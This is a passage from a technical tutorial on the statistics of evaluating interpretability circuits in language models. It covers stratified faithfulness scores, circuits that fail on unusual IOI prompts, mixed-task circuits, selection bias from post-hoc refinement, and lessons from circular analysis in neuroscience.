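With only 20 rare prompts, the researcher could tell 0.20 from 0.98 but not 0.80 from 0.98. Drawing equal numbers of prompts from each stratum makes the rare stratum's interval less than half as wide and reduces overall precision only slightly, as long as the overall mean still weights the strata by their true shares of 90% and 10%.

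Most circuit papers average the logit differences across prompts before dividing, instead of averaging per-prompt scores, and this changes the weights. If d_h is the gap between the full model and the empty circuit in stratum *h*, the overall faithfulness is Σ W_h d_h f_h / Σ W_h d_h. Suppose the gap is 7 for the common prompts and 1 for the rare ones. The same two scores, 0.98 and 0.20, now give an overall faithfulness of 0.97 instead of 0.90. Failures are therefore easiest to miss in strata where the full model's logit difference is small.

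### Early tests of the IOI circuit on unusual prompts

Scores above 1 can also cancel scores below 1 in an average, and the IOI circuit sometimes scores far above 1. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where the three-step algorithm should fail. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention both names twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. The "TripleIO" prompts mention the correct name three times.

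| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit beats the model on the new prompts because the test's ablation leaves the heads that detect repeated names with input only from the second "John". These heads can therefore detect only that "John" occurs twice, even when "Mary" does too. The circuit then suppresses "John" and gives the right answer. On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so this flaw has no visible effect.

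Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the two variants. These contained every head in the original circuit, and their edge overlap with it was 92% and 85%. The model therefore seems to use the same heads on all three kinds of prompt, and the original circuit leaves out some of those heads' inputs.

A different approach is to look for the inputs with the largest errors. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs of a prompt and a replacement prompt. When both prompts in a pair mentioned the same place and object, the IOI circuit's divergence averaged 0.59 but reached 8.83 in the worst pair. Another pair, with a divergence of 7.07, had a prompt in which Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicted "Stephen", while the circuit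 confidently predicted "Jacob".

Their main experiment allowed any prompt to be paired with any replacement. Because six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, they suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. That list is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four pairs with a kiss use the same prompt with different replacements. Three of the six distinct prompts on the list involve a basketball. The experiment with matched places and objects supports the idea better, since its ten worst prompts are all different and seven of them involve a kiss or a necklace.

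They then grouped all the pairs by object. The circuit did especially badly on the kiss and necklace prompts, but also on some others. The dataset has only eight objects, so only two or three words support the hypothesis about romance. They found that seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file", but they couldn't confirm any general explanation. The greater-than circuit did worst on late start years such as 94, which was predictable because so few later years remain.

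A random sample is good for estimating high percentiles but not the maximum. The largest of 59 randomly drawn errors has a 95% chance of being above the true 95th percentile, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. But if the circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

A circuit can also score well in every stratum and still combine separate mechanisms. Most search methods average each edge's score over the whole dataset, so they return one circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks.

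They used IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which item is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with "Box D contains the", so the answer is "key". For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit on each task alone and one on an equal mixture, always with 600 prompts and 5% of the model's edges. They then scored all three circuits on separate test prompts for each task. The table shows three of the ten combinations they tested with EAP-IG. Each cell gives the score on the first task, then the score on the second.

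| Model and tasks | First task's circuit | Second task's circuit | Mixed circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B: addition, entity binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: IOI, sequence completion | 0.94, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.88, 0.46 |
| GPT-2 small: IOI, sequence completion | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |

In GPT-2 small, each task's circuit is nearly useless or worse on the other task, yet the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both, as well as the separate circuits do. Someone who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Even when only 30% of the prompts were IOI, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on IOI.

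In the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore contains less than half of the addition circuit's edges but matches its score of 0.92. The separate circuits evidently included many edges they didn't need, which left room for a second mechanism within the same 5%.

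With the cruder EAP method, two of nine combinations didn't show the effect. In one of them, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had effectively captured a single task.

### Testing variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of the four tasks by changing the complexity (such as three names instead of two), the syntax (such as the order of the names) or the domain (such as "Person X" instead of "Mary"). They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests between variants that differed in only one of these ways.

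To decide whether a circuit transfers, they compared its score with that of the circuit found on the target variant, using the same test prompts. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they set by resampling the test prompts 2,000 times and measuring how much the same circuit's score changed. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They excluded one pair because the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on it, which made the denominator of the faithfulness formula nearly zero and the floor about 122 points. That left 136 pairs.

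| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. In entity binding, the position of the queried item matters a great deal. When Qwen2.5-7B is tested on prompts about the last of eight items, the circuit found on such prompts scores 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first item scores 0.27.

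Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. But a circuit counts as failing to transfer if its shortfall is detectable, even if it is small. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall is between 5.9 and 7.8 points, and one of those failed circuits still scores 0.92 on the other variant. If failure required a shortfall of at least 10 points, four of the seven pairs would still fail in both directions.

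The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, the two might overlap, or one circuit might just be better than the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for IOI prompts that mention the correct name first scores 0.59 on its own test prompts and 0.52 on prompts with the names reversed. The circuit for the reversed order scores 0.85 on its own prompts. The first circuit loses only 7 points on the reversed prompts, but it fails the transfer test because it scores 33 points below the other circuit there.

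The noise floor also accounts for variation in the sample of test prompts but not in the sample of discovery prompts. A different sample of discovery prompts could have produced a worse circuit for the same variant. A useful control would be to find a second circuit for that variant using different discovery prompts and score it in the same way.

Counting only shortfalls also makes some transfers look better than they are. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the dedicated circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit's effect is nearly twice as strong as the model's.

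Edge overlap is again a weak indicator of function. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for the rest. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data reached only 0.58.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If a dataset contains several mechanisms, a researcher could separate the prompts before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues propose a method that does this without knowing which task or variant each prompt comes from:

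1. Score every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

When the method was applied to mixtures of tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2 small, the circuits for sequence-completion clusters scored highly on that task and close to zero on nearly all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, so splitting the data alone didn't produce this pattern.

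Results within tasks were more mixed. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, 87–100% of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The cluster circuits worked on clearly different variants for four of the seven pairs and less clearly for a fifth pair, while random groups produced a visible boundary for two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

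For the within-task tests, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the true number of variants, because the usual rule for choosing it gave a median of ten when there were only two or three. Someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know the true number but could try several.

Clustering can also separate prompts that a single circuit explains. On Llama-3.1-8B, 199 of the 200 prompts for the simplest version of sequence completion formed their own cluster, even though each version's circuit transferred to the others. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which still need a transfer test.

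### Variation from sampling, wording and single prompts

Circuits can also differ between strata because the search is noisy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation. Resampling variance comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, rephrasing variance comes from changing the wording, and sample-wise variance is the spread in one circuit's scores across prompts.

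They reduce the first kind with a new method, CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG scores edges. Both methods move the input in small steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original and record the gradient at each step, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, while CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results.

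In an invented example with two steps, activation A rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, when it has no effect on the output, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, when the gradient is 10. CEAP correctly calculates A's contribution as 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 5 by the total change of 1 and gets 5. Activation B rises by 0.5 in each step with a constant gradient of 2, so both methods correctly give it 2. EAP-IG would therefore rank A above B, although B contributes twice as much.

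Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks contributions correctly when they are additive, and that EAP-IG doesn't. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and the two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. Some of the instability in earlier studies therefore came from the scoring method.

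Better scoring did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits for IOI and greater-than prompts also differed by template.

They consider the third kind of variation mostly harmless. For one subject–verb prompt, a circuit with 31 edges missed the ideal faithfulness of 1 by only 0.27, but some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Such extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the model's own effect, the denominator, was close to zero. In this invented example, the effect is the change in probability between the counterfactual prompt and the original:

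| | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Absolute error | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.080 | 0.90 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 21 |

The circuit is wrong by the same amount on both prompts, but one score looks good and the other looks absurd. Averaging the two scores gives 10.95, while dividing the average effects gives 1, because the errors have opposite signs and cancel. Neither summary describes the circuit well, so a researcher who analyses small strata should also report absolute errors.

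The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's effect is small, it is also spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. The circuit for prompt 2 may not be terrible, but it still doesn't explain the model's tiny effect there. Small denominators also can't explain the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, such as the circuit predicting "Jacob" when the model predicts "Stephen", because KL divergence isn't divided by the model's effect.

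*Query Circuits* (2026) introduces a score designed for individual inputs and finds a separate circuit for each question. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average. Each stratum here contains only one prompt, the extreme case of stratification, so each circuit explains only one answer.

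### Prompt families as the unit of explanation

A compromise is to explain groups of prompts that have similar circuits. Franco, Tassis and colleagues call these groups prompt families in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They used 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders. Their method works backwards from the answer to identify the signals that made each attention head attend to a particular token. They represent each family by the circuit most similar to the others in it.

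The circuit families differ from model to model. GPT-2 small has two, one for each name order, and the template's wording hardly matters. In Pythia-160M, the wording matters most. Gemma-2 2B's circuits don't divide cleanly into families, and circuits for the same template are barely more alike than circuits for different templates.

How clearly the families separate also depends on the units compared. They were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the specific signal each edge carries, and blurrier when they compared only edges or nodes. One of GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads belongs to both families' circuits but responds to different signals in each. It responds to something like "second item in a parallel pair" when the correct name comes second in the opening clause, and to more general cues about sentence structure when the name comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions,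 and the researchers call them suggestive, not conclusive.

Wu and colleagues observe the same dependence on templates but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. A task can have any number of templates, so nobody can find all the circuits, and an intervention that works on known templates may fail on a new one. In one example, patching a circuit should have made the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They see template-specific circuits as a weakness of current models, which use several algorithms where one would do. Training models with mostly zero weights didn't clearly help, because it increased the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

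Which view is more useful depends on whether someone can tell in advance which family a new prompt belongs to. In GPT-2 small, name order seems to be enough to tell, so two explanations might cover many untested wordings. A later version of the study by Franco and colleagues supports this kind of generalisation. In mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI prompts in four languages grouped first by name order and then by language. In Pythia-160M, a new wording might need a new circuit, which is the problem Wu and colleagues describe.

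Most of this evidence compares which edges or signals the circuits contain, which is a weaker test than checking whether they transfer. For the two name orders in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for one order also worked on the other, although their method describes circuits in less detail. Circuits from separate families may therefore still work on each other's prompts.

Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would be risky without an independent way to identify those prompts, because any prompt on which the circuit failed would belong to a different task, and no result could count against the explanation.

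### Why word frequency gave a different result

The earlier study of rare and common words found almost no specialisation. This is compatible with the failures above, because changing a word's frequency changes which word the model copies but not the prompt's structure, while reversing two names or asking about another item in a list changes which part of the prompt the model must use. Sequence completion, the task most like the word-frequency one, is also the one where all nine pairs of variants transferred both ways.

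The two studies also used different tests. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for common words did much worse on rare words than circuits for rare words did on common ones. This would probably count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' criterion. But the edges found only for some bands improved results on all of them, so the weaker circuits were incomplete rather than specialised. Adding edges in the same way to the 86 one-way pairs would show how many of them are also due to incomplete circuits.

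### How strata chosen afterwards can rescue a claim

Splitting data into strata can help a researcher defend a bad explanation as much as find its faults. Suppose a researcher tests whether a circuit behaves differently in each of 20 strata, using the 5% significance level. If it behaves the same in all of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. The IOI prompts have 15 templates and two name orders, and the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has eight objects, which gives 240 combinations. Tests on overlapping strata aren't independent, so the exact chance differs, but false findings are still a problem.

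Chance differences between strata can also make a weak circuit appear to meet a faithfulness target. Suppose the circuit's true faithfulness is 0.76 in each of 20 strata, and the researcher scores 20 prompts from each. If prompt scores within a stratum have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best stratum will score about 0.97 on average and the worst about 0.55. If the researcher drops the five worst strata, the expected mean rises to just over 0.80, which would meet an 80% target that the circuit actually misses. The researcher could probably find something the five strata have in common and describe them as a separate mechanism.

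The same move is sometimes correct. GPT-2 small may really use other components when the gift is a kiss. But the ten worst prompts can't both suggest this idea and confirm it, since any ten prompts will have something in common. A fair test would compare new romantic objects, such as a rose or a love letter, with new ordinary ones.

### Fixing, reporting and transferring strata

The simplest protection is to define the strata before scoring the circuit, using features that anyone can read from the prompt, such as its template or name order. The researcher should also decide in advance how much weight each stratum gets in the overall score. If a new stratum seems important later, the researcher can test it on fresh prompts in the next round. Statistical corrections for repeated testing help only if the researcher counts every division of the data they tried.

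The report should then give the score, number of prompts and confidence interval for every stratum, and name the worst one. The lowest of 20 scores will usually be too low and the highest too high, as in the example where equal strata ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. So the researcher should retest the worst stratum on new prompts before concluding that the circuit fails there or narrowing the claim to exclude it.

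A claim that a model uses different mechanisms on two strata needs transfer tests in both directions, with each stratum's circuit tested on the other stratum. All the circuits should have the same number of edges. Each transferred circuit's score should be compared with the score of a second circuit, found on new prompts from the stratum being tested. If the second circuit does just as badly, the search is probably at fault. The tests should also be repeated on random groups of the same sizes, because a pattern that also appears in random groups isn't evidence of a difference between the strata.

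## Why a claim looks better on the data that shaped it

Dropping the strata where a circuit did worst is only one way to raise its score after seeing the results. Every other part of a claim can be changed for the same purpose. Some changes raise the score by fitting chance patterns in the prompts, and others by making the claim easier to satisfy. The score will fall again on new prompts if a change has only fitted chance patterns, but an easier claim will keep its high score because it is just as easy to satisfy on new prompts.

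### Adjustments that raise the score

Suppose a researcher has a circuit and a candidate function for IOI. In each of 100 tests, the researcher swaps the circuit's activations between two prompts and uses the candidate function to predict which name the model will now favour. The prediction is right in 74 tests. The table shows how five changes could affect that score (all figures are invented).

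| Change made after seeing the results | New score | Likely score on new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarge the subgraph by adding the best of 50 other heads | 79% | 74% if none of the heads matters |
| Coarsen the function, so that it predicts only "a name from one of the two prompts" | 98% | 98% |
| Drop a template that failed in 8 of its 10 tests | 80% | 74% if those failures were bad luck, 80% if the template really is different |
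| Change the metric, so that a prediction counts as right if the name merely becomes more likely | 88% | 88% |
| Change the ablation, so that swaps happen only between prompts with the same template | 83% | 83% |

The first row assumes that each of the 50 heads changes the result of six tests, and is as likely to break a test as to repair it. None of the heads helps on average, but the best of the 50 will still repair about five more tests than it breaks. The coarser function in the next row would score 98% even if the swap did nothing, because the model would then answer with a name from the original prompt.

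Changing the ablation can have a much larger effect than it does here. For example, the sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B lost all its accuracy when the ablation changed.

There may be a good reason for each of these changes. But three options for each of five choices already give 3^5 = 243 versions of the claim, and the researcher reports one.

### The best of 200 candidates

Suppose 200 candidate explanations each agree with the model on exactly 80% of all possible prompts, and a researcher scores every candidate on the same 100 prompts. Each score has a standard error of

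√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

Assume for now that the scores are independent and roughly normal. A normal score lands more than 2.58 standard errors above its true value about once in 200 draws, so one of the 200 candidates will typically score above 0.90. The expected maximum of *m* such scores, in standard errors, is

E(max) = ∫ z · m · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For 200 candidates this comes to 2.75, so the best score will average 0.80 + 2.75 × 0.04 = 0.91. The selection bias is 0.11, although no candidate is better than any other. (An exact calculation gives 0.90, because agreement scores have a slightly shorter upper tail than the normal distribution.)

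| Candidates | Best score, 100 prompts | Best score, 400 prompts | Best score, 1,600 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, and four times as many prompts cut it in half.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the one with the best score also tends to be better than average. If the true scores vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the same approximation gives a best score of about 0.96 for a candidate whose true score is about 0.88. That candidate is better than average by about 0.08, but its measured score is too high by about the same amount.

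Versions of one circuit are also far from independent. They share most of their edges and face the same prompts, so an easy batch of prompts raises all their scores together. This shared luck makes every score less certain, but it doesn't favour one candidate over another. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks to

2.75 × 0.04 × √(1 − ρ)

The bias is 0.08 when the correlation between candidates' results is 0.5, 0.03 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, two candidates get different results on only about 3 of the 100 prompts. Small edits to one circuit therefore produce much less bias than 200 unrelated circuits would. Switching to other units or another ablation usually makes the candidates less similar, which increases the bias.

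### A bound that covers every candidate

A researcher can also calculate a margin of error that holds for the whole list at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one agreement score on *n* independent prompts misses its true value by at least ε is no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of *m* scores misses by that much is at most *m* times as large. Setting this total equal to *d*, the accepted risk of error, and solving for ε gives

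ε = √(ln(2m/d) / (2n))

With 100 prompts and 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), the margin is 0.14 for one candidate and 0.21 for 200. If the best of 200 scores 0.91, the researcher can be confident only that its true score is at least 0.70. The margin holds no matter how strongly the candidates are correlated, so it is often wider than necessary when they are close variants of each other.

Because *m* appears inside a logarithm, the number of prompts needed grows slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. A margin of 0.05 takes about 740 prompts for one candidate and about 1,800 for 200 candidates. But covering all 2^32,491 subsets of GPT-2 small's edges would take about 4.5 million prompts.

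### Fitting the sample, the generator or the evaluation

These formulas all describe overfitting to the sample, where a claim depends on which prompts the researcher happened to draw. The edges that appeared in only one sample of the word-frequency study are a likely example, and bootstrapped circuits are unstable for a similar reason. A larger sample from the same source reduces this overfitting.

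A larger sample doesn't help if the claim is fitted to the prompt generator, the set of templates and word lists behind the prompts. The original IOI prompts never repeat the correct name, so no number of them could have revealed that the circuit lacks the inputs needed to detect a repeat. Suppose a circuit agrees with the model on 95% of prompts from 15 templates but on only 70% of prompts with other wordings. A million prompts from the 15 templates would measure the 95% to within 0.2 percentage points, even if the circuit was chosen as the best of 200 candidates, but would not reveal the 70%.

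Shared templates also make the sample effectively smaller, because prompts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, then 150 prompts from 15 templates carry about as much information as 40 independent prompts.

A claim can also fit the evaluation method, as when a circuit scores well only because it suits the values used to replace ablated activations. The circuit would then score just as well on new prompts with new wording, so detecting the problem requires a different ablation or a test without ablation.

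### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain researchers ran into the same problems earlier. Functional MRI (fMRI) estimates activity in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed how easily this produces false findings in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010). They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling.

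They then looked for voxels that were more active during the photographs than during rest, using a common threshold (p < 0.001, in clusters of at least three voxels). They found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass p < 0.001 by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at very lenient settings.

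Bennett and colleagues point out that even with this correction, researchers will overestimate an effect if they select the voxels where it appears large and then measure it in those voxels with the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

One of their examples used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis had three steps:

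1. Use all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions.
2. Train a classifier on the odd-numbered runs to recognise the type of object and the task.
3. Test the classifier on the even-numbered runs.

The classifier recognised both the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers. Although they trained and tested the classifier on separate runs, they had already used the test runs to help select the voxels. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

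A circuit study would repeat this mistake if it selected heads using all the prompts and only then set some prompts aside to test what the heads do.

Their other example shows that circular analysis can distort a correct discovery. They simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, and located it by looking for voxels that respond more to A than to D. They found the right region, but noise affected which voxels at its boundary were selected, and those with a high reading for A were more likely to be included. When they then compared A with B in the selected voxels, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would produce five. A circuit's borderline edges are like these boundary voxels. Selecting them because they raise the logit difference on some prompts will exaggerate how much they raise it.

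Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. The distortion may often have been small or affected only a side result, so they didn't conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong.

Splitting or trimming a dataset after seeing the results can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which neurons show no overall change after a treatment. The researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some neurons had seemed quiet only by chance, so their measured activity would have risen without the treatment. Similarly, a circuit will tend to score better when it is measured again on the prompts where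 it did unusually badly, even if the researcher has not improved it.

### Forking paths

A researcher who tries 200 versions of a claim knows how many they tried. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a version of the problem that is harder to notice, in which a researcher runs only one analysis but chooses it after seeing the data. If different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis, the reported result is still one of many that could have appeared.

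Gelman and Loken write the usual test as T(y; φ), where *y* is the data and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, measures and comparisons. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. They call it "fishing" when a researcher tries many values of φ and reports the best result. They think most researchers instead run a single test, T(y; φ(y)), whose choices depend on the data.

For example, two psychology studies from 2013 looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on the colour of women's clothes and the other on their voting intentions. The clothing study compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. The clothing study reported an effect for women in general, and the voting study reported opposite effects for single and married women. Each set of choices seemed natural given the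 results and gave a significant finding. In another study, on men's arm size and political attitudes, an effect became significant in the US sample only after the researchers removed two survey questions they considered unreliable.

The same thing can happen with a head that has no real effect on the output. Suppose a researcher looks at its measured effect on all the IOI prompts and on each of the two name orders separately, then tests whichever of the three looks clearest. The researcher runs one test at the 5% level, but will report a false effect about 11.5% of the time.

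For the same reason, *m* in the uniform bound has to include every claim the researcher could have reached. Six yes-or-no decisions that depend on the results lead to 64 possible claims. With 100 prompts, that widens the margin from 0.14 to 0.20, even if the researcher scores only the final claim.

Researchers may not be able to reconstruct these decisions afterwards. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they no longer know which came first. Circuit researchers can easily fall into the same habit, because an experiment may take only minutes.

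### The case for refining a claim

Post-hoc refinement is also how most discoveries happen. The Backup Name Mover Heads, for instance, entered the IOI explanation this way. Gelman and Loken write that in their own research, the "most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". They consider refining a hypothesis in light of the data good practice, and they worry that strict rules could hold science back.

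Some improvements are also too large for selection to explain. With 1,000 prompts, the uniform margin for 200 candidates is 0.07. If a revision raises agreement from 0.74 to 0.99 on those prompts, choosing it from 200 options can't explain the gain, although the revision may still have fitted the generator or the evaluation method. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons matter much less when effects and samples are large and measurements are precise. Circuit researchers can meet these conditions more easily than most psychologists because prompts usually take little effort to produce.

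A researcher could also reply that a paper should report what the data showed, not only what its authors expected. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but they say the researcher must then give up the p-value, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. The finding becomes a promising lead, which can still be badly wrong. They describe a team that found a large effect of political attitudes on perception and decided to repeat the study before publishing. The team estimated that the repeat had a 99% chance of giving a significant result, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

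### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers debate whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts it accommodated, meaning facts used to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising fact by luck, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant.

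Data can support a theory even if its author built the theory to fit them, though some philosophers have gone further than Whewell and denied this. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, finds that 30% of the draws are black and concludes that about 30% of the tickets are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though they completely determined it.

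An example from Patrick Maher seems to show that predicting results supports a claim more than fitting the claim to them afterwards. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same list of 100 results, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more about toss 100, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

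Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. This account fits both cases. The person with the urn adjusts a single number to fit many draws, so there is little room to overfit. The person who recites the tosses has a separate entry for every toss and could have fitted any sequence.

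On this view, measuring the average effect of one chosen head on 1,000 prompts is like drawing from the urn, while choosing a few hundred of 32,491 edges on 100 prompts is closer to reciting the coin tosses. Whether the claim came before or after the data matters only as a clue to how much freedom the method had to fit that data. The clue is useful because readers often can't see how many versions a researcher tried.

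*Model Selection* discusses the Akaike information criterion, which lowers a model's score according to its number of adjustable parameters. A penalty that counts only parameters would not account for the search that produced a circuit, because the circuit may have no fitted numbers and still have been chosen as the best of thousands of candidates.

Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when the theory is fitted to them afterward. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree, while one who fits a theory to existing data can change the theory instead. This probably matters less for circuits in open models, because anyone with the prompts and code can repeat the measurement.

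### Dead salmons in neural networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has its own version of the salmon problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with entirely random weights, and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, also predicted whether reviews were positive or negative better than chance on sentences outside its training data.

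The salmon's brain activity was noise and would probably have appeared somewhere else in another scan, but the probe would succeed on new reviews too. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so the averages probably retain some information about which words a review contains, and the probe can learn from that. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. Testing on held-out sentences can't reveal this mistake, because it comes from the evaluation method.

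Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks each:

| Task | Trained model | Result against randomised networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer does significantly better, although every layer clearly beats guessing |
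| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Locations of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers do clearly better |

For the last task, they randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which already contain some information about location. According to the paper, random layers weaken this information, but the R² it reports is higher after those layers (0.38) than before them (0.12), so the size of the effect is unclear.

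The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT's layers contain nothing more than random layers do. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single randomised network that matches the trained one prevents a significant result. Méloux and colleagues found that the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, which hints at a real difference that the test was too weak to confirm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12, to correct for testing each of BERT's 12 layers, would require at least 239 randomised networks.

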